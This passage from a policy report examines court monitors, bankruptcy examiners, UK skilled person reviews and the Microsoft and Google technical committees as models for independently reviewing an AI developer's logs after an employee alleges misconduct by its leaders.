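The comparison is imperfect because Trump was under investigation and wanted protection from the investigators. An official who asked for a reviewer would be trying to help an investigation, so the court's concern about obstructing one would not apply. The ruling is more directly relevant to a developer that wanted a court-appointed master to review its seized logs before the FBI could. Its leaders might point to the damage a false accusation would do to them, but the court held that the stigma of a possible prosecution was not enough.

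### Apple's monitor

Apple's dispute with its monitor began after Judge Denise Cote found Apple liable in July 2013 for helping five large publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. Her injunction in September required Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training, and provided for a monitor under Rule 53 to evaluate them. The plaintiffs (the Justice Department, 31 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) recommended the candidates, and Apple could not propose its own without their agreement. Cote appointed their choice, the lawyer Michael Bromwich, on October 16.

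The relationship went wrong almost immediately, as the Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015) recounts. The injunction told the monitor to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, which Apple took to mean that he should wait. Bromwich asked to interview board members within six days. He said he had understood from private conversations with Cote that she wanted a fast start. When Apple's outside lawyers resisted, he wrote to urge the chief executive and directors to deal with him directly. All of Bromwich's earlier monitorships had come from settlements, and he seems to have expected the same cooperation from a company that was still appealing. A developer that denied an allegation would probably behave more like Apple than like the companies that had settled.

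The second fight was over the monitor's fees. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee, and $1,025 an hour for a lawyer with the antitrust expertise he lacked. His first two weeks cost $138,432. Under the injunction, the plaintiffs approved the fees and Apple paid them, so the monitor was negotiating his pay with the company's opponents. The appeals court called the arrangement "a machine for making conflict". Mediation later brought the rate down to $1,000. An official who suspects an AI developer of wrongdoing probably shouldn't set the reviewer's fees.

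Apple asked Cote to suspend the injunction while it appealed. Bromwich responded to its criticisms in a sworn declaration, which the plaintiffs filed with their own papers, and Apple then asked Cote to disqualify him. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2014) refused both requests. In February 2014 an appeals panel also refused to suspend the monitorship, but only after the plaintiffs had accepted a narrow reading of the injunction. Under that reading, Bromwich could assess Apple's compliance programme and how the company explained it to staff, but could not investigate whether employees were obeying antitrust law. He could request only documents and interviews relevant to the programme.

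In May 2015 the Second Circuit let Bromwich stay. It thought a court's appointee should not have filed a declaration through one of the parties, but held that Cote had been entitled to keep him on the limited record before it. It also relied on the narrower reading of the injunction, under which he could not look for new violations even though the company had already lost at trial. Reviewing an AI developer, by contrast, would consist of looking for a violation. The limit came from the terms of this injunction, however, and another court could write a broader one after a finding of liability.

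Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but placed more of the blame on Apple. The injunction gave Apple ten days to raise an objection with the plaintiffs, and if they could not settle it, Apple could take it to the judge. Apple mostly let its complaints build up. It objected to the early interviews only when the 90 days were nearly over, and to the hourly rate almost two months into the monitorship. When Apple raised a problem, Cote dealt with it promptly. A similarly quick procedure would be worth copying in an AI review, where logs could be lost during a few weeks' delay.

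### Three versions of the employee's allegation

A federal court needs a live case before it can appoint anyone. It can then appoint a master for limited work, such as managing discovery, even if a party objects. To appoint a reviewer with broad investigative powers, it usually needs either the company's consent or both a finding against the company and an order for the reviewer to enforce. The technical committees for Microsoft and Google fit this pattern, because both came with final judgments. A monitor imposed before trial needs some other basis, such as a preliminary injunction, which normally requires the plaintiff to show that it is likely to win.

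If the employee has made a report but nobody has sued, a judge cannot appoint a special master under Rule 53. The official would first need a legal claim against the developer and someone entitled to bring it. If the company fired the employee for making the report, the employee might be able to sue. But that case would be about the firing, and the developer would resist handing over logs unrelated to it.

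Now suppose a state has just sued the developer, accusing it of making illegal campaign contributions. The judge could appoint a technically skilled master over the developer's objection if no available judge could do the work in time. The master could settle disputes about which logs to preserve and hand over, and screen the logs for privileged material. The master could not decide whether the leaders had run the campaign, or search the company for other misconduct. A neutral expert could examine the evidence and testify about it.

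Confidentiality would be hard to maintain by this stage, because complaints are normally public. Under the reasoning in the HSBC case, the master's report might also become public if the judge relied on it. Courts are reluctant to keep such papers secret without a reason. In Apple's case, the Second Circuit unsealed the letter that disclosed Bromwich's rate after asking the parties, who consented. A developer would have much better reasons to ask for secrecy about its model weights and security.

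If there is a suit and the company agrees to a reviewer, the judge can approve much broader duties, perhaps as broad as Kieffer's in his first year. The consent should cover the whole review, because Kieffer's authority ended when the department no longer liked the terms. It should also come from someone not under suspicion. If the chief executive is one of the accused, the independent directors would have to consent, and they might know very little about what the model had been doing.

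A company could also agree to a review before anyone had sued, but its agreement would not create a case. Federal courts decide real disputes, and a judge might well refuse a suit filed only to give the reviewer a court title. Even if the judge took it, the filing would put the allegation on a public docket. The official and the developer could sign a private contract instead, but if the developer withheld its logs, the reviewer would have no judge to ask for a quick order and would depend on whatever the contract provided.

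## Reviewers appointed before wrongdoing is established

Three kinds of reviewer can start work with the authority of a court or regulator before anyone has established wrongdoing, but each needs some other justification. The size of a company's debts can justify a bankruptcy examiner, and the risk of harm before trial can justify a monitor while a lawsuit is pending. British financial regulators can send a "skilled person" into a bank because they have concerns.

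### How a bankruptcy court gets an examiner

Under section 1104(c) of the US Bankruptcy Code, a creditor, a shareholder, the US Trustee or anyone else with a stake in the case can ask for an examiner. After a hearing, the judge must order the appointment if it would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and others with a claim on the company, or if the company owes more than $5 million, excluding trade debts, taxes and money owed to insiders.

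The second ground requires no evidence of fraud. Congress wanted the management of every large bankrupt company to be checked on request. A legislative statement reprinted in the U.S. Code (2024) describes the debt threshold as a way to ensure an adequate investigation of "fraud or wrongdoing on the part of present management". A House report reprinted in *Title 11—Bankruptcy* recommends appointing an examiner instead of a trustee, who would take control of the company, wherever an examiner would give equal protection.

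The examiner cannot be a creditor, shareholder or insider of the company, or have worked for it in the two years before the bankruptcy. The examiner also cannot later serve as the trustee or the trustee's lawyer, so an examiner cannot gain a well-paid second job in the case by finding fraud. An AI reviewer could accept a similar ban on later work for the developer, its rivals or anyone suing it.

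Examiners usually get documents and testimony through Rule 2004 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. It allows a court to order almost anyone, including outsiders such as the company's banks and auditors, to answer questions about the company's conduct and finances. If someone refuses, the examiner can go back to the judge.

The examiner must file a report that includes any facts they find about fraud, dishonesty or mismanagement. Court filings in bankruptcy are public by default, but the judge can protect trade secrets and confidential research, and shield people from "scandalous or defamatory" material. These exceptions would cover much of what an AI developer and its accused leaders would want to keep private, but probably not the fact that an examination was under way.

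### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars in a few days. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, handed control to John Ray, a specialist in corporate failures. Ray's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell began to investigate, but the firm had worked for FTX before the collapse, so critics doubted it could be impartial.

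The US Trustee asked for an examiner on December 1. FTX and its creditors' committee objected that an examiner would duplicate their own investigations at the creditors' expense and create a security risk for the company's cryptocurrency codes. An AI developer might raise a similar security objection about its model weights. Judge John Dorsey refused the request in February 2023. He expected an examiner to cost tens of millions of dollars and probably more than $100 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX Investigations are Plenty, No Need for Independent Examiner, Judge Rules*.

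The statute calls for an examiner to conduct such an investigation "as is appropriate". Dorsey thought this phrase let him decide that no investigation was appropriate. Other bankruptcy courts in Delaware and New York had read the phrase the same way, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, reversed Dorsey in January 2024. Judge Restrepo wrote that "as is appropriate" describes the investigation, while "shall" makes the appointment compulsory. The first ground already lets a judge weigh everyone's interests, so the second would add nothing if it did too.

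Dorsey had also pointed out that Ray was independent of the founders. The appeals court found this irrelevant and unpersuasive. The law bars a bankrupt company from acting as its own examiner, and neither the company nor its creditors' committee has to publish what it finds. Judges still control the scope, depth, length and cost of the examination. They can also approve a reorganization plan before the examiner reports, which makes it harder for a creditor to use an examination to stall the case.

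Back in Delaware, Dorsey used this control to keep the examination short, siding with FTX and its creditors on its limits (ABI's *New FTX Bankruptcy Probe Should Be Limited and Fast, Judge Says*). On March 20, 2024, he approved Robert Cleary, a former federal prosecutor, and gave him 60 days to summarize the existing investigations and recommend any others. Cleary also had to answer three questions that came from the appeals court's opinion:

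1. Had Dorsey been right to let FTX hire Sullivan & Cromwell?
2. Had the existing investigations dealt adequately with fraud by employees, and did any of those employees still work there?
3. Had they dealt adequately with FTX's use of its own digital token to inflate its value?

*Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) describes how the examiner's team met its deadline. The team read hundreds of documents from three law firms that had investigated FTX, spoke to those firms' lawyers dozens of times, and met with the government agencies involved. It generally did not interview witnesses or go back through original documents that others had already reviewed. The law firms withheld a few items, for reasons that Cleary accepted.

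This method was fast, but it depended on the earlier investigators being thorough and honest. A reviewer checking a new allegation against an AI developer would have no earlier investigations to summarize. Cleary also did not communicate with anyone who would not reveal their identity. That rule would exclude an AI company employee who was afraid to give a name, even if the tip pointed to a specific log the reviewer could check.

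The part of Cleary's report most relevant to AI developers is about earlier whistleblowers at FTX. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven people who had alleged improprieties. FTX kept no record of such complaints, so Quinn Emanuel reconstructed them from severance agreements. It concluded that FTX's lawyers had not properly investigated the claims before settling them.

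One of the whistleblowers, a lawyer at Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda, raised concerns about its handling of customer funds. The lawyer was fired after less than three months and received $2 million. An executive complained in writing that the company misled regulators and investors. FTX's lawyer Daniel Friedberg told the executive that the letter had been a mistake and that an apology to Bankman-Fried was in order. The executive left with a settlement worth more than $16 million. FTX also paid one whistleblower's law firm more than $200,000 a month for general advice and received a single three-page memo.

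At least some of these employees had seen real problems months or years before the collapse. An outsider with access to the accounts might have confirmed them, but nobody could appoint an examiner while FTX was still solvent. These cases are not a fair sample of whistleblower complaints, because they come from a company that turned out to be a fraud, so they are little help in estimating how often an allegation against an AI developer would be true.

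In his first report, Cleary mostly endorsed others' work. He found no error in the decision to hire Sullivan & Cromwell and no need for more work on employee fraud or the token. He recommended looking further into three matters: the firm's work on Bankman-Fried's purchase of shares in the trading company Robinhood, possible claims over FTX's purchase of an exchange called LedgerX, and holes in the balance sheet of FTX's American business.

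He estimated that this second phase would take about ten weeks and cost no more than $3 million (Cleary (2024), in *Motion for (I) Authority to Conduct Additional Investigations*). Nobody opposed it. In a report that September, he concluded that Sullivan & Cromwell had no conflict of interest and had not ignored red flags in the Robinhood deal, and that FTX probably had no claims over LedgerX, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Examiner Clears Sullivan & Cromwell in Robinhood Shares Deal* (2024).

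The examination cost far less than Dorsey had feared, mainly because he had kept it narrow. It uncovered no major new fraud, but it gave an independent answer to the suspicion about the law firm, which had billed more than $170 million in the bankruptcy by March 2024. An innocent AI developer would want the same kind of answer, but sooner. More than 15 months passed between the request for an examiner and Cleary's approval, and his first report took another two months.

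Cleary's procedure for releasing reports could work for AI developers too. He first filed each report under seal. For the second, he proposed giving FTX, the creditors' committee and the US Trustee seven days to agree on which privileged passages to remove. If they disagreed, he would publish everything else and the judge would rule on the disputed passages. FTX could therefore delay those passages but not the whole report.

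### Lehman Brothers, Celsius and First Brands

Other examiners have done much more original work than Cleary. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the court approved Anton Valukas as examiner in January 2009. His team collected millions of documents and interviewed more than 250 people. His report of about 2,200 pages, published in March 2010, explained how Lehman had used a transaction called Repo 105 to move up to about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. The report cost tens of millions of dollars.

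Valukas also traced what happened to a warning from inside the bank. Matthew Lee, a senior vice president, wrote to management in May 2008 about problems with Lehman's accounts, and a few weeks later told its auditor, Ernst & Young, about Repo 105. Valukas found that the auditor did not pass this on to the board's audit committee. Lehman failed that September, so a 14-month examination would have finished too late to help anyone act on Lee's warning before the collapse.

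The examination of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender, was much faster. The court approved Shoba Pillay as examiner in September 2022, and she published her final report in January 2023. She relied largely on internal messages and records, and found that Celsius had run its business very differently from how it had described it to customers and had spent heavily to support the price of its own token. An AI developer's logs might allow a similarly fast review if the allegation were narrow enough.

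The case of First Brands, an auto parts maker, shows how a budget can end an examination early. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 and admitted that it could not find $2.3 billion connected to its off-balance-sheet financing. One of its creditors demanded an independent investigation. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Independent Bankruptcy Probe of First Brands Crash* (2025) reported that the US Trustee joined the demand, citing serious allegations of fraud, and asked for a faster hearing.

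Judge Christopher Lopez agreed to an examiner in November 2025. The examiner had a budget of $7 million and had to consult First Brands and its creditors on a detailed work plan. Lopez approved the lawyer Martin De Luca for the role in January 2026. In his first report, filed in April, De Luca found that First Brands had paid bonuses to employees whose accounting adjustments inflated its profit margins. He also found that the company had chosen its auditor so that it could "do what we want" (Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026)).

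By May, De Luca was running out of money. He said the investigation had expanded around the world and he would have to stop or overspend. The lenders replied that everyone had negotiated the cap carefully, that De Luca had knowingly exceeded it, and that the company could not afford both a bigger budget and a bankruptcy plan (Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Lenders Oppose Budget Hike for Fraud Investigation* (2026)). In June, Lopez refused to raise the limit to $10 million. In August, he rejected the company's plan and ordered its liquidation.

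A cap on an examiner's budget protects creditors, but it can also reward a company for making its affairs hard to follow. An AI reviewer's budget should perhaps include a reserve that the appointing authority can release without the developer's consent. The scope of a review can also be disputed. In its 2015 bankruptcy, the casino company Caesars wanted a limited examination but the judge approved a broader one, and the examiner found possible damages of up to $5.1 billion, according to ION Analytics.

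De Luca, the First Brands examiner, alleged that the company's founder, Patrick James, had diverted money to his own accounts. Federal prosecutors had indicted James. His lawyers called De Luca's report unfair and his cooperation with prosecutors inappropriate (Truck Parts & Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy*). The leaders of an AI developer would raise the same concern about cooperation before letting a reviewer in. If they thought everything they told the reviewer would go to prosecutors, their lawyers would probably advise them to say nothing.

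### How rare examiners are

The legal scholar Jonathan Lipson has done the main empirical work on how often courts use examiners. *Understanding Failure* (2010), his study of several hundred bankruptcies of large public companies, found that someone requested an examiner in roughly 15% of cases and courts appointed one in roughly 7%. Nearly all of these companies would have been far above the $5 million threshold. *Examining Success* (2016), which Lipson wrote with Christopher Marotta, extended the research to more than 1,200 cases, including smaller ones. Someone requested an examiner in about 9% of all cases, and courts granted about half of the requests.

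Examiners were rarely appointed, partly because judges treated the appointment as optional, but also because in most cases nobody asked for one. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in 1990 that examiners were mandatory above the threshold, and a government lawyer told the Third Circuit that this had not led to a flood of requests. The US Trustee filed fewer than ten motions for an examiner in all of fiscal year 2022. Lipson argued on the Trustee's side in the FTX appeal.

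One likely reason is that the bankrupt company pays for the examiner, so creditors who ask for one leave less money for themselves. Some may also use the threat of a request to bargain for a better deal. An AI employee would have neither motive, but the official in the hypothetical case might still hesitate, since ordering a review that found nothing could be embarrassing. A legal power to appoint reviewers may therefore go unused.

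### The Trump Organization's monitor

The examiners all went into companies that had already failed, but Barbara Jones, a retired federal judge, went into one that was solvent and strongly denied wrongdoing.

In September 2022, after an investigation of more than three years, New York Attorney General Letitia James sued Donald Trump, three of his children and his company, the Trump Organization. She accused them of inflating the value of his properties in financial statements they gave to lenders and insurers. She sued under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud in business.

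James asked the court to act before the trial. A company called Trump Organization II had registered to do business in New York on the day she sued, and she argued that the defendants might move assets out of the court's reach, which they denied. On November 3, Justice Arthur Engoron found that James was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction. It barred the defendants from transferring major assets without two weeks' notice and provided for an independent monitor to oversee the Trump Organization's financial disclosures while the case continued.

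Engoron appointed Jones later that month. Both sides had proposed her, which may have reduced conflict of the kind Apple had with its monitor. The Trump Organization had to pay her, explain its corporate structure, warn her of any planned restructuring, and show her the financial information it gave to lenders and insurers. She reported to the judge and monitored the company's conduct from then on. The parties left the question of past fraud to the trial.

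Jones's letters to the court were measured. In August 2023, she reported that some of the company's disclosures to lenders had been incomplete. Engoron ruled the next month, before the trial began, that the defendants had committed fraud. In November, Jones reported about $40 million in cash transfers that the company had not told her about, including $29 million sent to Trump for taxes. But she said the company was generally cooperating. In January 2024, she described errors and inconsistencies in its financial disclosures. Trump's lawyers accused her of exaggerating small mistakes to keep a job that had already cost the company more than $2.6 million.

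Engoron relied on the January letter in his final judgment the following month. He ordered the defendants to pay more than $350 million plus interest and kept Jones as monitor for at least three more years. Her appointment had begun as a temporary precaution, but her reports helped justify a lasting remedy. Lawyers for other companies may therefore fight harder against an interim monitor.

In August 2025, a New York appeals court threw out the financial penalty as excessive but left the monitorship and other restrictions in place. The five judges disagreed sharply about the rest of the case, and some wanted a new trial. Both sides appealed to the state's highest court.

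The injunction is a poor model for testing an unconfirmed report, because James had to sue in public and show that she would probably win before Jones could start. An official with only one employee's account of a few screens could not show that. But the order for advance notice would be useful in an AI review, because a court could require the developer to give notice before deleting logs or retiring a model, even if the court was not yet ready to let a reviewer examine them.

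### Skilled person reviews in the United Kingdom

British financial regulators can require a report on a firm without a lawsuit, a bankruptcy or an accusation. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the report is written by a "skilled person", who may be an accountant, a lawyer, a consultant or a technical specialist. The power belongs to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which mainly protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which mainly guards against the failure of banks and insurers.

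The report can cover any matter on which the regulator could demand information. The regulator can demand information it reasonably needs to do its job, and it does not have to allege a breach. It may use a review to diagnose a possible problem, watch a known risk or check that a firm has repaired its systems. A review can lead to enforcement, but many end with the firm agreeing to make changes.

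Usually, the regulator tells the firm what the report must cover, the firm proposes a reviewer, and the regulator approves or rejects the choice. Since 2013, the regulator has also been able to hire the reviewer itself, though the firm still pays. Direct appointment would be the obvious choice if the firm's leaders were under suspicion, since they would otherwise propose their own investigator.

The firm and anyone who provides it with services, such as an outside computing company, must cooperate with the reviewer, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this. When the firm hires the reviewer, their contract must let the reviewer speak directly to the regulator and pass on serious concerns. The duty on service providers could be especially valuable in reviewing an AI developer, because a cloud company might hold its own records of when someone used a model, and the developer's leaders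 could not alter them.

The FCA typically commissions a few dozen skilled person reviews a year, and the PRA usually commissions fewer. The reviews generally cost firms tens of millions of pounds a year in total, but individual reviews vary enormously in size. Both regulators publish totals, which let outsiders see how often they use the power, but they do not normally name the firms. Root Martinez's argument for reporting on monitorships would support publishing more about the results.

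Section 348 of the Act also protects the contents of a review. Confidential information that the regulator receives about a firm must stay secret unless those concerned consent or an exception applies, and disclosing it unlawfully is a crime. A publicly traded firm may still have to tell investors about a review if the news would significantly affect its share price. A publicly traded AI developer could face the same requirement.

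One section 166 review began with an allegation much like the AI employee's. In November 2013, Lawrence Tomlinson, a businessman advising the British government, published a report accusing the bank RBS of pushing healthy small businesses into difficulty so that its restructuring unit could profit from them. In January 2014, the FCA appointed the consulting firm Promontory to find out whether this was true.

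Promontory delivered its final report in September 2016. According to the FCA's summary, it found that the unit had often treated its customers badly, but it did not find that RBS had set out to push viable businesses into the unit, which was the most serious accusation. If Promontory had been asked only whether Tomlinson's main claim was true, it would have cleared the bank and missed most of what had gone wrong.

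The FCA declined to publish the full report, but journalists obtained a copy, and a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018. The accusation had been public from the start, so small business owners and their representatives in Parliament had strong reasons to demand the details. A review of an AI developer would be more likely to stay secret if few people knew about it, but nobody could promise the developer that a legislature would never ask for the report.

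The review also took more than two and a half years, partly because it covered many customers' files over several years. A review that long would finish well after a political campaign had ended.

### Which trigger could fit an AI allegation

The debt threshold's great advantage for a confidential review is that meeting it does not imply wrongdoing. A law could similarly make every frontier AI developer above a certain size subject to review. If reviews were also routine, news of one would do less damage. Suppose that a regulator inspects each of five developers twice a year at unpredictable times, and also orders one review a year because of an allegation against one of them. If someone hears only that a review is under way, the chance that an allegation prompted it is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the regulator ordered reviews only after allegations, the chance would be 100%.

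The official cannot decide when to look based on size alone, though. An examination under section 1104(c) still begins with a request, and the official needs a rule for deciding whether the employee's report justifies one. The logs might be gone by the time of a routine inspection six months later.

Requiring an official to show a likely win in court before a reviewer can start is too demanding. In the earlier example, where H was nine times F, the threshold for acting publicly was only 10%. If a judge took "likely" to mean a chance above 50%, the official would have to wait far past that threshold before any reviewer could start.

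The threshold for a review should be lower still, because a confidential review does less harm than a public accusation. Suppose that a review, including the risk of a leak, does a tenth as much harm as a false public accusation, and that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Reviewing is then better than waiting if the report is more than about 1.1% likely to be true, and better than acting publicly until that probability reaches 90%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would narrow this range, and an official cannot measure a 1% chance. But under these assumptions, a fairly weak report about a very serious harm can justify a review.

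A regulator's concern is therefore the most suitable trigger of the three. It requires no bankruptcy or lawsuit, and a regulator can act on one employee's report while the events are still happening. But it also carries the greatest risk of abuse. An official could feign concern about a developer because its leaders supported a rival party, and that temptation would be strongest when the allegation is about a political campaign, as it is in the hypothetical case. British firms can ask a court to review a regulator's decision, but judges tend to defer to regulators on how closely to supervise a firm.

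The US Bankruptcy Code has a more precise test that might help. Section 1104(e) requires the US Trustee to ask a judge to appoint a trustee to take over a company if there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" that its current leaders took part in fraud, dishonesty or criminal conduct in running it. The judge decides whether to grant the request. If an AI review used the same test, the official would have to point to something specific, such as what the employee saw, on which screen and when. A rumour that the chief executive favoured certain candidates would not be enough.

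## Technical committees with access to source code

An official with reasonable grounds for suspicion would still need reviewers who could understand an AI developer's systems. The closest precedents are the technical committees that US judges set up at Microsoft and Google. Both companies had already lost in court, but the committees are good evidence of what outside engineers can do inside a technology company and how long they take to start work.

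### The Microsoft committee

When an appeals court removed Lawrence Lessig as special master in 1998, no court had yet decided whether Microsoft had done anything wrong. By November 2002 the courts had held that Microsoft illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly then approved a settlement that let outside engineers into the company.

The judgment called for a committee of three experts in software design and programming. The government plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose one, and those two chose the third. Unless both sides agreed to an exception, a member could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and could not work for either for two years after leaving the committee.

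Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it a permanent office at its headquarters. Members could interview employees, copy documents and inspect systems. To study the source code, they signed a version of the confidentiality agreement that Microsoft already used for that purpose. They could share what they learned only with Microsoft, the plaintiffs and the court, and could not make public statements.

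The government could not use the committee's findings as evidence, but it could use its own inspection rights to follow up on anything the committee pointed out. Judge Kollar-Kotelly also heard the committee's views. The KGI blueprint, *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes regular meetings between her and the committee about Microsoft's compliance.

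By 2006 the committee and its staff had grown to 40 people, with offices near Microsoft's sites in Washington State and California. They tested Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before release and installed software in Microsoft's facilities to monitor data traffic.

Their hardest job concerned the protocols that Windows used to communicate with servers. Microsoft had to document these so that other companies' servers could work with Windows. It expected to finish in nine months, but the work took years because engineers who understood the protocols had left and its internal records were poor. Microsoft had 10 people on the project at the start and 800 by late 2008.

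In 2005 a project called Troika began comparing Microsoft's documents with what the software did. It used parsers, programs that read the traffic between Windows and a server according to the rules in the documents. If a parser could not interpret a message, the documents were probably wrong or incomplete. Reviewers found thousands of problems in the documentation over the years. The committee gave Microsoft deadlines for dealing with them, such as seven days for high-priority problems and 17 for medium-priority ones, and sometimes wrote the missing text itself.

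An AI reviewer could use the same idea and check a developer's access logs against a cloud company's own records.

The judgment was due to expire in 2007, but parts of it lasted until May 2011, mainly because the documentation was late. Arnao and colleagues consider the committee a success. One of them works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, and they rely heavily on an article by three people who helped enforce the judgment, including the committee's former general manager. The committee clearly found and fixed a great many errors, but how much it helped competition is harder to say.

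It also never had to decide whether a particular executive had done something wrong. An engineer willing to explain a protocol to an outsider might say much less about the chief executive.

### The European Commission's monitoring trustee

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, tried to get similar access to Microsoft without a judge's order. In March 2004 it found that Microsoft had abused its market power, partly by withholding protocol information from makers of competing servers. It ordered Microsoft to propose an independent monitoring trustee and pay for the trustee's work. The trustee would have access to Microsoft's employees, documents, premises and source code.

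The Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, in October 2005 from a list of candidates Microsoft had proposed. Barrett judged Microsoft's documentation inadequate, and the Commission relied partly on his advice when it fined the company €280.5 million in July 2006. The American committee's findings could not have served as evidence in this way.

In September 2007, the EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) upheld most of the 2004 decision but struck down the part about the trustee. The Commission could itself investigate Microsoft and hire outside experts to help. But the trustee could act on his own initiative or at another company's request, with no time limit, and could demand access independently of the Commission. The court held that the Commission had no authority to give its investigative powers to such a trustee, or to make Microsoft pay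 for one.

The trustee's independence, which made him useful, was therefore a large part of the legal problem. The Commission later replaced the full-time trustee with consultants hired as needed.

A regulator that wants an independent reviewer inside an AI developer needs either the company's consent or a law that lets the reviewer demand access and settles who pays. Britain's section 166 is a law of this kind. In France, Google consented by making binding commitments to the competition authority about its dealings with news publishers, with a trustee to monitor its compliance. In 2024 the authority fined Google €250 million for breaking some of the commitments, including by not cooperating with the trustee, as Arnao and colleagues note.

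### Setting up the Google search committee

Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a technical committee for Google in December 2025, after a trial and a separate hearing on remedies. Google wanted to confine the committee to technical questions, but Mehta pointed out that Microsoft's committee also had broad powers to investigate. He wrote in his opinion that he was "wary of being called in as a referee" on small details. But the government had conceded that Google should be able to object to almost anything, so he gave the company a broad right to object.

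Technical expertise does not always end a dispute. A different technical committee oversees the injunction that the games company Epic won over Google's app store. MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Epic complained to the judge that this committee had accepted one of Google's plans on the wrong grounds.

Mehta appointed the first three members of the search committee on January 21, 2026. The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, who became chair. A group of states led by Colorado chose Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive, and Google chose John Abowd, a Cornell economist. In May these three added Dirk Bergemann, a Yale economist who studies online markets, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive who had spent 14 years at Microsoft (Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to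 committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*).

The first three could not start until they had signed a services agreement, a confidentiality agreement and an indemnity agreement, under which Google protects them from the cost of being sued over their work. The negotiations lasted until March 30, 68 days after the appointments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) records that Google sent its first draft of a fourth agreement, on source code and algorithms, on April 14. Nobody had signed it by May 4.

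The committee also had to write a plan for keeping Google's information secure. On April 2, the plaintiffs forwarded the committee's request to Google for any security standards it recommended, a list of the laws it thought applied, and an interview with an employee who knew the subject. The plaintiffs followed up regularly by email and phone. Google said it had identified the right person, but by May 4 it had not named that person or sent anything else in response.

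When the committee demanded documents about Google's licensing agreements on April 27, Google responded much faster, sending a first batch four days later. The status report is the plaintiffs' account, so it may not include Google's side of the delay over the security contact.

The members also set up a company to employ staff, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and built a secure digital workspace. They sent Google their first invoices on April 8 and were paid by April 28. Mehta had expected setting up the committee and its procedures to be slow, and had allowed one of the judgment's six years for it.

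Under the judgment, no court could require a member to testify about the case, and members and staff could not work for Google or its competitors for a year after leaving. At a hearing on July 14, the members asked for their staff to have the same protection from testifying, and for a clearer rule on later jobs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) from July 30 shows that the two sides were still negotiating both points, along with indemnity for the staff.

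By August 14 they had agreed on the first two. The proposed rule on testimony, set out that day in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), covers work done for the committee but not wilful misconduct. The proposed rule on later jobs lists 11 companies as competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Members and staff could ask Mehta for an exception. The indemnity for staff was still unsettled four and a half months after the committee began work. The August report does not mention whether anyone had signed the source code agreement.

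Many people who can inspect a frontier model will want their next job at a company that trains one. A one-year ban on taking such jobs would make AI reviewers more independent, but some of the best candidates would probably turn down the work.

The arrangement could still change, because both sides have appealed. In July the government was asking the appeals court to uphold the finding against Google and toughen the remedies, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Mehta had refused in May to pause the remedies during the appeal, reasoning that Google did not yet face irreparable harm because no competitor would receive its data for months.

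### How much may the company see?

The committee depends on information from Google's competitors and others, much of it confidential. Google has a right to object to the committee's recommendations, but that is hard to do without knowing what they are based on. The two sides agreed that Google should see some of this material but disagreed about how much, and they took the dispute to Mehta on May 1.

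Google wanted its lawyers to receive every outside document, submission and piece of data that the committee had "considered", at the same time as each recommendation. It gave four main reasons in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of May 20, which sets out both sides' positions:

- The recommendations affect valuable property, so due process requires a real chance to answer them.
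- The time for objecting starts when a recommendation arrives, and Google would lose some of it by having to ask for documents.
- Google cannot challenge the withholding of a document if it does not know the document exists.
- At trial its lawyers would have seen the same evidence and cross-examined the people who supplied it.

Google was willing to leave out the committee's own deliberations and notes of its conversations with outsiders.

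The government wanted to disclose only the information that the committee had "relied upon" for the important parts of a recommendation, and to leave out anything repetitive. The committee could describe the information instead of handing over the document. The government mainly worried that people would stop talking to the committee, and some had already asked whether Google would find out that they had contacted the committee. A DuckDuckGo executive told the court that Google's approach could expose competitors' business plans.

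The government illustrated its rule with an imaginary company, Acme, that sends the committee information supporting a particular limit on how much a competitor may rely on Google's search results. If the committee runs its own tests and arrives at the same limit without using Acme's information, Google would see the committee's reasons but not Acme's submission.

On May 29, Mehta mostly sided with the government. He trusted the committee to separate important information from the rest and noted that Google could still ask for more. He thought free discussion between the committee and outsiders was worth some delay.

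The Colorado group wanted to keep competitors' business plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless Mehta ordered disclosure. Google replied that these lawyers had handled such plans throughout the case without trouble, and that it needed to check whether an applicant for its data really meant to compete. Mehta chose the Justice Department's middle position. Google can see the parts of a plan that the committee relied on if it believes in good faith that it needs them to decide whether to object, and any dispute goes to Mehta.

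Mehta departed from the government's proposal on one point. Google can ask to show an outsider's information to more of its own people. The government wanted to require Google to go to court if the outsider did not reply. He ruled that Google should get the access without going to court, because someone who does not answer gives up the right to object.

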